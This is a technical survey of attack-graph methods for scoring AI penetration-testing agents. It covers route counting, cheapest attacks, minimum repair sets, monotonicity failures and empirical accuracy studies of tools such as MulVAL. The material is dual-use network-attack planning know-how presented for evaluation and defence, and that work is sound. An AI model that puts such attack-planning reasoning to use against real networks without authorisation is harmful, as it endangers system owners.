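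Whether a step was relevant is harder to settle. A simple test counts a step as relevant if the attacker can reach it and then get from there to the goal, but this also accepts useless detours. Suppose an attacker can move between a workstation and a central server in either direction, but can reach the database, its goal, only from the central server. If an agent that already holds the central server attacks the workstation, the step passes because the workstation leads back to the central server, yet the agent gained nothing. A stricter test requires a route to the goal that includes the step and never takes the same host twice. When the graph has cycles, deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed route is quick to check.

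An evaluator can avoid the difficulty by counting the steps the agent still has left, before and after each move. The attack on the workstation leaves that count at one, so it earns no credit. How quickly a program can compute the count depends on what the steps require.

### Two million routes

A route through the layered range with no unnecessary steps takes one host in each of the first nine layers and then the target, so there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 ten-step routes. Counting them is easy because the graph has no cycles. Each host in the first layer has one route to it. The number of routes to any later host is the sum of the routes to the hosts that can attack it, which gives 5 for each host in the second layer and 25 for each host in the third. The program uses each of the 230 edges once.

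Listing the routes means writing out almost 20 million steps, which a computer can do but nobody could read. With twenty layers, there are only 480 edges but about 19 trillion routes, and a program that lists a million routes a second would need 221 days. Ou and colleagues had this problem with the first version of MulVAL on their real network of 20 machines.

Cycles make even counting routes hard. If the five hosts in each layer of the 50-host range can also attack one another, the graph gains 200 edges, and the attacker can take several hosts in a layer before moving on. If each attack starts from the host taken last and no host appears twice, there are 325 ways through each of the first nine layers and 65 ways to reach the target within the last, which gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ routes. The count is still manageable because the attacker can't return to an earlier layer, so a program can multiply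 the counts for the separate layers. It can't split up the count this way in an irregular network with cycles throughout.

Evaluators should therefore avoid scoring agents by the share of routes they explored, because adding the sideways links would cut that share by a factor of about 10¹⁸ even if the agent did the same thing.

### The cheapest attack

For most scoring, an evaluator needs only the cheapest way to the goal. The cost of a step might be its expected duration, or simply 1 if the evaluator wants to count steps. When every step needs a single foothold and there is one target, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest route:

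1. Give every host the agent already holds a cost of 0, and every other host an infinite cost.
2. Choose the host with the lowest cost among those not yet processed.
3. For each host it can attack, add the cost of the step. If the total is lower than that host's current cost, replace it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen host is the target.

A host's distance from the start can't fall after the program has processed it, because any other route to it would pass through a host at least as far away. On the layered range, the program checks each edge at most once and finds that the goal is ten steps from the internet. An agent that holds one host in the third layer has seven steps left, and it still has seven left if it takes a second host in that layer.

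*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes a model of this kind used in Core IMPACT, a commercial penetration-testing tool that has planned attacks automatically since 2010. Each action needs one compromised host and compromises another, so the best attack on a single target is a shortest path. Actions are weighted by how long the exploit takes and how often it works. The tool offers the user several attacks because the best one in such a crude model may not be the best on the real network.

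With several targets, the shortest attack overall may not include the shortest route to each one. Suppose an attacker can take each of three targets in two steps through its own gateway. The attacker can also reach a management server in two steps and take each target from there in one more. Using the separate gateways takes six steps in total, but going through the management server takes five. Hoffmann identifies this as the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the shortest network connecting a starting point to a set of chosen points. The problem is tractable for a fixed number of targets but NP-hard when the number can grow.

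Steps that require the attacker to have gained several facts cause the same difficulty, even with one target. For example, suppose a vault opens only with *m* different passwords, and several servers each hold some of them. The attacker needs one step to take over each server, one to read each password, and one to open the vault, so an attack that uses *s* servers takes *s* + *m* + 1 steps. Since *m* + 1 is fixed, the shortest attack uses the fewest servers that together hold all the passwords.

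Finding the fewest servers is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Any set cover problem can be written as a vault of this kind, so a fast way to find the shortest attack would also solve set cover quickly. The construction also works for several targets if we replace each password with a target host that the same servers can attack, and leave out the vault.

Taking the most useful-looking server first can make an attack longer than necessary. Suppose an attacker needs six passwords. Server A holds passwords 1 to 4, server B holds 1, 2 and 5, and server C holds 3, 4 and 6. An attacker who starts with A has to take all three servers, for a total of 10 steps. Taking only B and C is enough, for a total of 9.

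### Counting shared steps twice

A variant of Dijkstra's algorithm can calculate a cost for every fact in the graph in polynomial time, but it counts a step's cost twice if two conditions depend on that step. It gives each rule application the cost of its own step plus the sum of its conditions' costs, and gives each fact the cost of its lowest-cost rule application. These sums treat the attack as a tree in which every condition has its own separate derivation.

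Suppose the attacker takes over a web server, uses it to steal a password and a security key in separate steps, and then logs in to a database that requires both, for a total of four steps. Getting the password takes two steps, including the attack on the web server, and so does getting the key. Adding these to the login step gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, because the attack on the web server is counted twice.

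The error can grow exponentially. If the database gives access to another password and another key, which together open the next machine, and this pattern repeats for ten rounds, the attack takes 31 steps but the sum is 4,093. Comparing sums can also lead to the wrong attack being chosen as the shortest. After two rounds, the attack takes seven steps but its sum is 13, so an unrelated chain of ten steps would be chosen instead. An agent that took the seven-step attack would then seem to need fewer steps than the optimum.

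Taking the largest of the conditions' step counts, instead of their sum, can underestimate the minimum. For the database it gives three steps, because it counts only one of the two thefts. The layer numbers in the 2002 exploit dependency graphs are maximums of this kind. The true minimum is never below the largest count or above the sum, so if the two are equal, the evaluator has the exact answer.

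An evaluator can often get a tighter upper limit by tracing back the derivation that the sums selected and counting each step once. These steps form an attack that works in the model, though it is not always the shortest. Hoffmann points out that the 2002 algorithms reinvented a technique of this type from AI planning. Planning researchers call the monotonic version of a problem "delete-relaxed" and use its solutions to estimate the distance to the goal in the full problem.

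### Probabilities and missing maps

An evaluator might also want to know how likely an attack is to succeed, for example to compare the difficulty of two ranges. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* gives formulas for this. For an AND node, the probabilities of its conditions are multiplied together. For an OR node, the probabilities that each option fails are multiplied together and the result is subtracted from 1. Both formulas also account for the node's own chance of success. They assume the branches are independent, so the result is only approximate when branches depend on the same earlier step.

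In the database example, if the attack on the web server works half the time and every later step always works, the attacker gets into the database half the time. The AND formula instead gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If either the password or the key were enough, the true figure would still be 0.5, but the OR formula would give 0.75. Exact methods avoid these errors but can take exponentially long. The algorithm in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, which handles cycles without deleting edges, worked on simulated graphs of 15,000 nodes, equivalent to at least 750 hosts with five flaws each.

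Hoffmann describes another problem with models that treat each attempt as independent. In these models, an attacker who repeats an exploit often enough is certain to succeed. In reality, an exploit that doesn't fit the target's configuration usually fails every time, so Hoffmann suggests allowing each exploit only once per target. Without such a rule, a model would overstate the chances of an agent that keeps repeating a failed command.

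The least-effort attack is also a harsh standard for an agent that starts without a map of the network, because it leaves out the scanning needed to find hosts and flaws. An agent that uses forty commands for a ten-step attack may have needed all of them. Hoffmann and co-workers modelled an attacker who starts with probabilities for each host's configuration and updates them after every scan or exploit. This attacker's best strategy would be a fairer standard, but their program could not solve models with more than one host, so they had to split the network into single-host problems.

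### The smallest set of repairs

An evaluator may want to find a set of repairs that blocks every attack, to score a defensive agent or to check whether a range has a bottleneck that every attacker must pass through. Checking for a single bottleneck is easy, because a program can remove each flaw in turn. Finding the smallest set of repairs that blocks every attack is NP-complete, as Jha and colleagues show by linking it to the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one from each set in a collection.

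In an example from Jha and colleagues, one attack uses steps 1 and 2, another uses steps 2 and 3, and a third uses only step 2, so ruling out step 2 blocks all three. They turn any hitting set problem into an attack graph by drawing a separate path to the goal for each set, with the set's elements as the steps. With *m* sets and *n* possible steps, the graph has only *mn* + 2 states, or 11 in the example.

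They also describe a graph that contains far more attacks than edges. It has a series of stages, and at each one the attacker can either use a particular step or bypass it. With 20 stages, the attacker can use 1,048,576 different sets of steps. A program that listed every attack before applying a standard hitting set method might never finish.

The layered range is an easy case. If the target has to remain unpatched, a set of patches stops the attacker only if it includes all five hosts in some earlier layer, since otherwise the attacker can get through every layer. The smallest sets that work have five hosts, and only nine of the 1,906,884 possible sets of five work. A standard minimum-cut algorithm finds one of these nine in polynomial time, because every step needs one foothold and every repair fixes one host. The problem becomes NP-hard if one software update can fix many hosts, or if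 attacks need several facts at once.

For harder cases, Jha and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that repeatedly rules out the step that appears in the most remaining attacks. It rules out at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times the minimum number of steps, where *d* is the largest number of attacks that share a step. This guarantee can be very weak. On the layered range, each host in the first nine layers is on 390,625 routes, so the factor is about 13.5 and the limit is 67 patches, which is more than the network's 50 hosts.

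The algorithm finds a set of five hosts. After it has patched one host, the other four in that layer are each still on 390,625 routes, while hosts in the other eight layers are each on only 312,500. It therefore keeps patching that layer until it has blocked every route.

Exact solvers can also do much better than their worst case. *SAT-Solving Approaches to Context-Aware Enterprise Network Security Management* (Homer and Ou, 2009) converts a MulVAL graph into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Each rule application becomes a statement that if the rule's conditions hold, the attacker gains the resulting privilege. The user assigns a penalty to each change to the network and each privilege the attacker keeps, and the solver minimizes the total. The user can also require certain facts to hold, such as the web server remaining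 reachable from the internet.

Cycles don't cause wrong answers in this formula. Two privileges that depend on each other could both be true without outside support, but the solver sets them to false because that lowers the total cost. A formula for the lowest-cost attack would need extra conditions, because two facts that support each other could otherwise appear to reach the goal at zero cost.

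The solver took 0.11 or 0.21 seconds on simulated networks of 100 hosts and 3.03 or 6.49 seconds on networks of 250 hosts, depending on how Homer and Ou set the costs. If the time kept growing at the same rate, 1,000 hosts would take roughly 8 to 19 minutes, although two network sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Homer and Ou caution that their networks were not realistic and that more closely interrelated configurations could take longer.

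Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) address a harder problem in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*. They look for the repairs that minimize an attacker's chance of success at each level of spending, assuming the attacker then responds in the best possible way. Their simulated networks averaged five flaws and five possible repairs per host, and each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The program solved more than half of the cases on networks of up to 800 hosts. On networks of 500 hosts, it was reliable with up to four repairs per host.

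Speicher and colleagues found that whether the search finished in time depended partly on luck. If it found a cheap and effective set of repairs early, it could rule out most of the alternatives, but otherwise it often ran out of time. An evaluator whose search doesn't finish can still check in linear time that the best set found so far blocks every attack, but cannot tell whether a smaller set exists.

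## When is monotonicity false, and how does that distort a score?

Minimum step counts and coverage figures taken from a logical graph depend on the assumption that attackers keep whatever they gain. On real machines, attackers can lose access in several ways. Some losses only mean extra steps for an agent, while others close a route permanently, and a logical graph looks the same in both cases.

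### How attackers lose ground

| What happens | What stops being true | Possible with no defender? | Can the attacker undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session on a host dies | attacker can run code there | yes | usually, by repeating the exploit |
| An exploit, failed or successful, stops a service | the service is running | yes | only if the service restarts |
| Wrong guesses lock an account | the account accepts logins | yes, if the range has a lockout rule | if the lock expires |
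| A password changes | the stolen password works | yes, if a script or the agent changes it | by stealing the new one |
| The agent reboots a host or breaks a firewall rule | a session or connection exists | yes | sometimes |
| A defender removes the intruder | attacker can run code there | no | if the way in is still open |
| A defender patches a flaw | the host has the flaw | no | no |

Only the last two rows need a defender, so monotonicity can fail even on an undefended range. One AI agent that Tung and colleagues tested had trouble with unstable sessions eight times in three runs. But in their own system's model of an attack, a failed exploit changes nothing, and a successful one only adds shells (command-line sessions).

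State graphs can represent losses, but only if the model includes them. In Sheyner's network model, the defender can only sound an alarm. Sheyner left out the steps an administrator might take to hinder an attack or repair the damage. Every exploit in the example network also succeeds, so the graph can't show a failed attempt that crashes its target.

A delete effect matters only if the attacker later needs the fact it removes. In Sheyner's example, the attack on the web server stops the web service, but none of the other four kinds of attack requires that service. An intruder who has carried out the attack has root on the server and no reason to repeat it. A modeller could therefore drop this delete effect without changing what the intruder can gain.

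A badly written rule can also make an intruder lose an ability in the model that they would keep in reality. Sheyner's rule for scanning ports through a proxy requires the intruder to have exactly user privileges on the source host. Read literally, it stops an intruder with root from running the scan, although the intruder in the thesis's own example attack runs it with root on the web server. Changing the condition to "at least user" fixes the problem.

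### What remains true when the losses are dropped

AI planning researchers drop delete effects on purpose, and Hoffmann (2011), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, sets out what this simplification preserves. A step *e* has preconditions pre(*e*), facts it adds, add(*e*), and facts it deletes, del(*e*). If *S* is the set of true facts, taking the step changes it to

(*S* \ del(*e*)) ∪ add(*e*).

A logical graph uses *S* ∪ add(*e*) instead.

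Take any real attack *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ. Let *Sᵢ* be the facts that are true after *i* steps, and let *Rᵢ* be the facts that would be true after the same steps if nothing were ever lost. If all preconditions are positive, *Sᵢ* ⊆ *Rᵢ* throughout:

1. At the start, the two sets are equal.
2. Suppose that *Sᵢ*₋₁ ⊆ *Rᵢ*₋₁. The next step was possible in reality, so its preconditions are in *Sᵢ*₋₁. They are therefore also in *Rᵢ*₋₁, and the step is possible in the graph.
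3. After the step, *Sᵢ* = (*Sᵢ*₋₁ \ del(*eᵢ*)) ∪ add(*eᵢ*), which is a subset of *Rᵢ*₋₁ ∪ add(*eᵢ*) = *Rᵢ*.

The marking algorithm therefore marks every fact that an attacker could really gain, so an unmarked fact is definitely out of reach. It may also mark facts that the attacker can't gain. The lowest-cost real attack also works in the graph at the same cost, so the lowest attack cost in the graph can't be higher than the real one.

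Wrongly assuming monotonicity can therefore only lower an agent's score on two common measures. Efficiency is the minimum number of steps divided by the number the agent took, and coverage is the number of hosts the agent compromised divided by the number it could have compromised. The graph's minimum may be too small, which lowers efficiency, and its count of available hosts may be too large, which lowers coverage.

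The guarantee depends on how the modeller words the facts. In Hoffmann's numerical example, *x* starts at 0 and the goal is *x* < 0, so ignoring every decrease makes an easy problem impossible. The same thing happens if an attack makes the fact "the antivirus is running" false and a later step requires it to be false. Dropping the delete effect would hide a real route, so the modeller has to state the condition positively, as "the antivirus is off".

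The facts and rules also have to be right in every other respect. In his paper on simulated penetration testing, Hoffmann warns that models of this kind do not contain everything that could happen on the real network, so a model without an attack doesn't prove that the network is safe. An evaluator can conclude that the graph is missing a fact or a rule if an agent reaches the goal in fewer steps than the graph's minimum, provided the log and the graph count steps in the same way.

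The minimum must also be exact, or at least an underestimate. An overestimate, such as a sum that counts shared steps twice, can give an agent too high a score.

### One pivot and two targets

A pivot is a host from which an attacker reaches others. Suppose an agent's goal is to take hosts B and C, which it can reach only from pivot P. It can take P from the internet, but exploiting P gives one session, which ends as soon as the agent moves to B or C.

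This attack takes three steps in the graph: take P, move to B, move to C. The agent actually needs four, because it has to take P again before moving to C. No attack can be shorter, since each of the two moves uses up a session and getting each session takes a step. A perfect agent therefore scores 3/4, or 0.75.

The result changes if exploiting P also stops the vulnerable service for good, as in Sheyner's web server attack:

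| What the attacker loses | Steps to take both B and C | Steps by the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| P's service, once exploited | 3 | 3 |
| The session, on each move | 4 | 3 |
| Both | impossible | 3 |

Losing the service does no harm while the session lasts, and losing the session adds only one step while the service still runs. Together, the two losses force the agent to choose between B and C. The graph correctly shows that the agent can take either host, but wrongly shows that it can take both. The best possible coverage is therefore two hosts out of three, and with ten hosts behind P it would be two out of eleven.

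*Who Said We Need to Relax All Variables?* (Katz, Hoffmann and Domshlak, 2013) gives resources that cannot be replenished as a prime example of where dropping delete effects goes wrong, because the simplified problem completely ignores that these resources get used up. A session on a host that the agent can't exploit twice is such a resource.

The error can be large even when every loss is recoverable. With *k* targets behind P, the graph's minimum is *k* + 1 steps and the true minimum is 2*k*, so a perfect agent's score falls towards 0.5 as targets are added. If P is itself five steps from the internet and each move from P to a target breaks the whole chain of sessions, the graph's minimum for ten targets is 15 steps and the true minimum is 60, so a perfect agent would score 0.25.

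On a single range, the error doesn't change the ranking of agents by efficiency, because it scales every score by the same factor. It can change the ranking when scores are averaged over several ranges. Suppose the true minimum is four steps on each of two ranges, but the graph for the first gives three because it doesn't account for a lost session. One agent takes four steps on the first range and eight on the second, and another does the reverse. Both should average 0.75, but using the graphs' minimums, the first agent averages 0.625 and the second 0.6875.

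### Scoring from the agent's actual position

Progress scores can err in either direction, because they depend on how the evaluator records what the agent holds during a run. One option is to keep every mark the agent has earned. The other is to remove the facts it has lost and calculate the remaining distance from what is true now. Here are both for a perfect attack on B and C, with a service that keeps running:

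| Agent's last step | True steps left | Steps left, keeping every mark | Steps left, from the true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| take P | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| move to B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| take P again | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| move to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each method makes one necessary step look useless. If the evaluator keeps every mark, that step is retaking P. If the evaluator starts from the true facts, it is the move to B, because that move gains one host and loses another.

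Starting from the true facts is still the better method. Keeping every mark gives too much credit to an agent that stops after taking B, because the agent appears one step from the goal when it is two steps away. It also makes a command sent through a dead session look possible. FF, the planner that Metric-FF extends, starts from the true facts for the same reason. For every state it considers, it ignores future losses but not past ones.

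The difference is greatest when a loss is permanent. Suppose the goal is C alone, P's service stops once exploited, and the agent uses up its only session on B. If every mark is kept, C still counts as one step away for the rest of the run. Running the marking algorithm from the true facts shows that C is out of reach and lets the evaluator identify the move that made it so, though the evaluator could not have predicted this from the graph before the move. The method also requires the evaluator to know when a session or service stopped, which an agent's own log may not show until the agent next tries to use it.

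### Tracking only what can be lost

A planner can also keep every delete effect. Hoffmann's survey of penetration-testing models includes two that allow this. The 2008 International Planning Competition used one of them, a 2005 model of insider attacks by Boddy and colleagues. The other, by Hoffmann and co-workers, lets an exploit crash its target. But planning with unrestricted delete effects is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

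Katz and colleagues examine a compromise in which some variables behave realistically and the rest keep every value they gain. For a reference graph, the evaluator would track sessions and fragile services exactly and treat everything else as permanent. The easiest attack in this model takes at least as much effort as in the logical graph and no more than in reality.

For one tracked item with two values, such as a session that is either open or closed, their method for finding out what is reachable works as follows:

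1. Mark everything the attacker can gain without changing the item.
2. Try each available step that changes the item, and mark whatever becomes possible.
3. Look for a step that changes it back. If there is one, the attacker can switch the item back and forth at will, because the other facts these steps need never disappear. The program can then treat both values as available and continue marking as usual.

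In the pivot example, taking P opens the session and moving to B closes it. The attacker can keep reopening the session, so the program correctly marks both B and C. If P's service stops for good, the program must also track the service. It combines the session and the service into one item with four values, tries B and C separately, and finds that the attacker can't return to P after either move.

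The method takes polynomial time if the number of tracked items and their possible values are fixed. But ten items with two values each become one item with 1,024 values, which raises Katz and colleagues' limit on how many changes the search may have to follow to over a million. They doubt that the algorithm is practical as a general guide for planners, but suggest that it may suit problems with a few resources that can't be replenished. A test range with one or two fragile services fits that description, though finding the lowest-cost attack is still NP-hard.

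An evaluator who only wants to know what the attacker can reach doesn't need to track every loss. Katz and colleagues prove that dropping the delete effects gives the right answer under two conditions: the attacker can always return the tracked items to their starting values, and no tracked items depend on each other in a circle. A session that the attacker can always reopen meets both conditions, so losing it affects only how much work the attack takes. Sessions that run through one another can violate the second condition, because one failure may end several at once. Checking the first condition is hard in general, though the builders of a small range may be able to do it by hand.

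Permanent losses are harder because the choices multiply. If an attacker has *k* one-shot items, each with *n* possible uses, each item can end up unused or spent in one of *n* ways. That allows up to (*n* + 1)ᵏ outcomes:

| One-shot items | Uses for each | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 5 | 60,466,176 |
| 20 | 2 | 3,486,784,401 |

An evaluator can avoid most of these combinations if the items are independent of one another. Ten one-shot pivots, each leading to its own two hosts, then need only 30 cases, three per pivot. The best possible coverage is 20 of the 30 hosts, consisting of the ten pivots and one host behind each.

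This shortcut fails when a later step depends on several choices. Suppose each pivot lets the attacker take only one of two hosts, and the range has locked servers that each open with a password from any of several of those hosts. Deciding whether an attacker can open every server is then the satisfiability problem, the NP-complete problem of determining whether some choice of true-or-false values meets a list of conditions. Katz and colleagues use the same construction in one of their proofs. Without delete effects the question is trivial, because the attacker can take both hosts behind every pivot.

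### Would a coarser description be enough?

Defenders of monotonicity usually treat these losses as details. Ou and colleagues argue that an attack that destroys something can still count as monotonic in a less detailed model. Hoffmann adds that an attacker who gains access rights and passwords typically keeps them, barring detection, which his models leave out.

For sessions, this means replacing "the attacker has a session on P" with "the attacker can get a session on P whenever one is needed". The second fact stays true when a session dies, as long as the exploit still works. A changed password also causes no trouble if the attacker can steal the new one in the same way. A temporary account lock is a borderline case, because a 30-minute lock adds no steps to the attack but uses up a quarter of a two-hour test.

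The coarser description can even correct the step count. In the pivot example, the modeller can merge "take P" and "move to B" into one action that counts as two steps, and do the same for C. The graph then gives the correct minimum of four steps for reaching both targets. But if a session sometimes survives a move, an agent can finish in three steps and score 4/3, so the evaluator can no longer assume that errors only lower the score.

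Such rewording doesn't help when a service stops for good, a flaw is patched or an account is permanently locked. The attacker could get a session on P when needed, but only once. On a defended range, detection is also too important to leave out, because the defender's job is to remove the intruder.

Methods based on monotonicity can answer many questions correctly even when attackers lose capabilities they had gained. For example, even with a one-shot pivot, a logical graph correctly shows an administrator that B and C are each at risk. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* therefore goes too far in claiming that such methods "are unable to represent real-world situations".

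## How accurately have generated attack graphs predicted real attacks?

Ignoring an attacker's losses can add false routes to a logical graph, but it can't hide a real one as long as the facts and rules are right. The facts and rules are often wrong, and few researchers have measured how much this matters by comparing a graph's predictions with actual attacks. In the best-known test, from 2015, attackers compromised a smaller share of the machines that the graph marked as open to attack than of those it marked as safe.

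### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a graph's predictions that come true, and recall is the share of actual events that the graph predicted. For machines:

- precision = machines both predicted and taken ÷ machines predicted;
- recall = machines both predicted and taken ÷ machines taken.

Suppose a graph of the three-server network marks the web server and the database server as open to attack, and attackers then compromise the file server and the database server. Precision and recall are both 50%. An evaluator needs both numbers, because a graph that marks every machine has 100% recall even if it contains no information about the network.

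The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. In this example the graph correctly predicts that the attackers reach the database server, but its only route there goes through the web server, and the attackers came through the file server. Its recall is therefore zero if the evaluator counts routes. A test that counts only machines can't show that a graph's individual steps are right, which they must be if the graph is used to score an agent's steps.

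### Eight networks and two teams

*An Empirical Test of the Accuracy of an Attack Graph Analysis Tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, *Information & Computer Security*, 2015) tested MulVAL's predictions on eight networks of fictitious organizations, with 199 machines in total. MulVAL used a list of flaws from the vulnerability scanner Nexpose and a description of each network's layout to predict which machines an attacker could get root access to. Two teams of experts then had two days to break in, and reported which machines they had taken over and which routes they had tried.

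| MulVAL's prediction | Taken | Not taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can get root | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Attacker cannot get root | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

The teams took 6 of the 80 machines that MulVAL had predicted would be compromised, a precision of 7.5%. They took 40 machines in total, so recall was 15%. Eighty machines picked at random would have included 16 of the 40 on average. The teams took 28.6% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as safe, so reversing every prediction would have raised precision to 28.6% and recall to 85%.

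A shortfall this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the 199 machines were independent. But the evidence is closer to eight observations, because machines on the same network often share software and settings, and a foothold on one can expose several others at once.

### What an untouched machine proves

If the teams compromised a machine that the graph marked as safe, the graph is definitely wrong, because it is missing a route that exists. A machine that nobody compromised may still be vulnerable, because the teams may have run out of time, preferred another target, or failed at an attack that someone else would have managed. An attack graph describes possible attacks, and the teams could try only some of them in two days.

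The precision of 7.5% is therefore a lower limit. Even if all 80 machines were really open, the graph would have missed at least 34 others, so its recall over all open machines would be at most 80/114, or 70.2%. Even after allowing for the teams' limited time, then, the graph missed at least about three in ten open machines.

Lack of time also doesn't explain why the machines marked as safe were compromised more often, unless the teams had some reason to avoid the others. The teams' reports of the routes they tried are useful because a failed attempt at a predicted step is better evidence of a false edge than a machine the team never attacked. A failed attempt isn't proof, since a more capable attacker may succeed with the same step, as in the retries by Jiang and colleagues.

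The result can be explained without assuming that human experts used tricks that no scanner or rule covers. Such tricks might make this an unfair test of the graph, but that matters little to an evaluator, because AI agents can use them too.

### Missed flaws and wrong privileges

Sommestad and Sandström traced the errors mainly to the scanner, Nexpose, and to the way MulVAL interpreted data about flaws. A graph can't include an attack on a flaw that the scanner missed, but adding the missed flaws recovered only 7 of the 34 machines.

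The larger error was in the privilege an attacker gains from a remote exploit. If an exploit gives root but the model records only a limited account, the graph includes the break-in but still marks the machine as safe from root compromise. With the privilege corrected, the graph covered all 40 machines that the teams had taken over.

Assigning the wrong privilege to an exploit causes more prediction errors than missing a flaw, because the mistake is repeated on every machine with a similar flaw. On the open ten-host network, missing one flaw removes one host from the prediction, while giving every remote exploit too low a privilege removes all ten. If the ten hosts form a chain, though, missing the flaw on the third host removes that host and the seven behind it.

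The corrected graph still isn't necessarily a good one. Both corrections add things that an attacker can do and remove nothing, so under monotonicity the graph keeps its original 80 predictions and gains new ones. That is enough to work out limits on its precision:

| Version of the graph | Taken machines it marks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7.5% |
| With the missed flaws added | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 7.6–14.9% |
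| With the privilege corrected | 40 of 40 | 100% | 20.1–35.1% |

In the last row, the graph marks at least 114 machines (the original 80 plus the 34 it had missed) and at most 199. Marking every machine would also give a recall of 100% and a precision of 20.1%, so perfect recall alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The correction was made after the attacks, when the right answers were known, so it would need testing on new networks. A graph can also mark the right machine but contain the wrong route to it.

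Such tests remain rare. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) present a program that simulates attacks and defences on attack graphs. They modelled their example on an emulated network in a test range but did not check the simulator's predictions against that network, and they note that such checks have little precedent. One obstacle is that the same attacker has to operate in both the simulator and the emulated network. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the attacker's choices rather than an error in the model.

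They did check one assumption, that false alarms are equally common everywhere on the network, and found it was wrong. Some attack steps set off more false alarms than others, and false alarms were more frequent in the part of the network with ordinary users.

### How much a scanner misses

In the master's thesis *Evaluation of two vulnerability scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, Hyllienmark (2019) measured scanner accuracy more directly by comparing reports from Nexpose and another scanner, OpenVAS, with what was on the machines. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Nexpose did better than OpenVAS, scoring 0.96 for installed applications and 0.78 for flaws.

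An F1 score of 0.78 isn't enough to work out how many flaws the scanner missed. It found 64% of them if every flaw it reported was real, but it may have found nearly all of them if many of its reports were false. Combining both scanners' reports improved accuracy by 8 percent over Nexpose alone. Neither scanner gave consistent results over three scans of the same machines, so graphs built from different scans of an unchanged network might differ. Hyllienmark concluded that neither scanner was good enough for a reliable inventory of a test range.

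Missed flaws matter more on longer routes, which are often the interesting ones in tests of AI agents, because a route disappears from the graph if the scanner misses any flaw along it. If a scanner has a 78% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, the graph has a 47% chance of containing a given three-step route and a 29% chance of containing a given five-step route.

### Fifty-four web tasks

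*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (Stevanovic and Wachter, 2026) compared MulVAL's graphs with known solutions instead of live attacks. Its 54 tasks come from two hacking competitions in which players exploit a flawed website to find hidden text. For each task, the benchmark lists the types of flaw a player has to exploit, based on the source code and published solutions.

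MulVAL found a route to a goal in all 54 tasks. In 28 tasks, the routes included every type of flaw that the known solution uses. They included half of those types in 2 tasks and none in the other 24, so mean coverage was 53.7%. An evaluator who checked only that the goal was reachable would have accepted all 54 graphs.

Coverage is a lenient form of recall. A required type of flaw counts as found if it appears in any route, even if the graph has the flaw in the wrong place or the rest of the route doesn't work. Only four tasks required two types of flaw. The graphs contained both types for one of these tasks, one type for two, and neither for the fourth.

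On average, 83.9% of a task's routes involved none of the required types of flaw. This share is 100% by definition in the 24 tasks without coverage and averages about 71% in the other 30. Stevanovic and Wachter call these routes "noise paths" and acknowledge that an agent would have to sort through a lot of unnecessary information.

However, a route unrelated to the known solution may still work. For example, a competition website may run outdated software that its designers never thought about, and a working route through that software would count as noise. Stevanovic and Wachter warn that limiting graphs to the annotated flaws could stop an agent from exploring other successful attacks. They did not run the routes in their evaluation, so the 83.9% could be mostly false routes or mostly working alternatives. The remaining 16.1% does not measure precision either, because a route with the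 right type of flaw can still fail.

Stevanovic and Wachter list four possible sources of error but have not yet measured how much each contributes. The scanners may overlook a flaw, the software that translates their reports may drop or mislabel it, the rules may not cover that type of flaw, or the rules may allow routes unrelated to the solution. The most frequently missing type, absent in six tasks, was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers. Either the rules or the translation of scanner reports could be responsible.

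### When language models write the rules

Drawing an attack graph's rules from accounts of real attacks might make them more accurate. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* tests this approach, using language models to extract attack steps, preconditions and effects from 20 written reports. The system fully recovered 300 of 334 annotated steps, partly recovered 32, and missed two. It did less well on preconditions and effects, which determine which steps a graph connects, with a precision of 85.3% and a recall of 77.8%.

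A missing precondition makes a step look possible when it isn't, which adds false edges, and a missing effect can cut off all the later steps that depend on it. Recall was 81.1% for preconditions and 74.6% for effects. In the final output, 34 of the 436 steps listed no effect, so no later step could build on them. Language models also drafted the annotations and helped check them, with people reviewing the results, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

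The system derived the chosen goal for 19 of the 20 reports, but some of the attack routes it generated never happened. One ransomware report covers several criminal groups that got in by different methods. The system gave victims in separate incidents the same name, so access gained in one incident could satisfy a precondition in another. One resulting route combines an attack through a service provider, stolen login details and a flaw on the victim's own machine. The report supports every step but does not describe them as one attack.

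The single failure occurred because the system treated a starting fact as something the attacker had to achieve. The attackers needed a connection between two machines that was presumably already part of the network. The system didn't list it among the starting facts, and no earlier step produced it, so the goal appeared unreachable. The builder of a test range could supply that connection in one line.

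### When language models write the whole graph

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models write complete attack graphs for cars. The team compared the graphs with four attacks that security researchers had documented on a Jeep, a Mercedes, a Nissan and a BMW. For each car, the models received a description of its electronics and material from a collection of known flaws and reports on other cars. The team removed the documented attack on that car from the collection and withheld the car's name. Each model wrote ten graphs per car, 320 in total across all the models.

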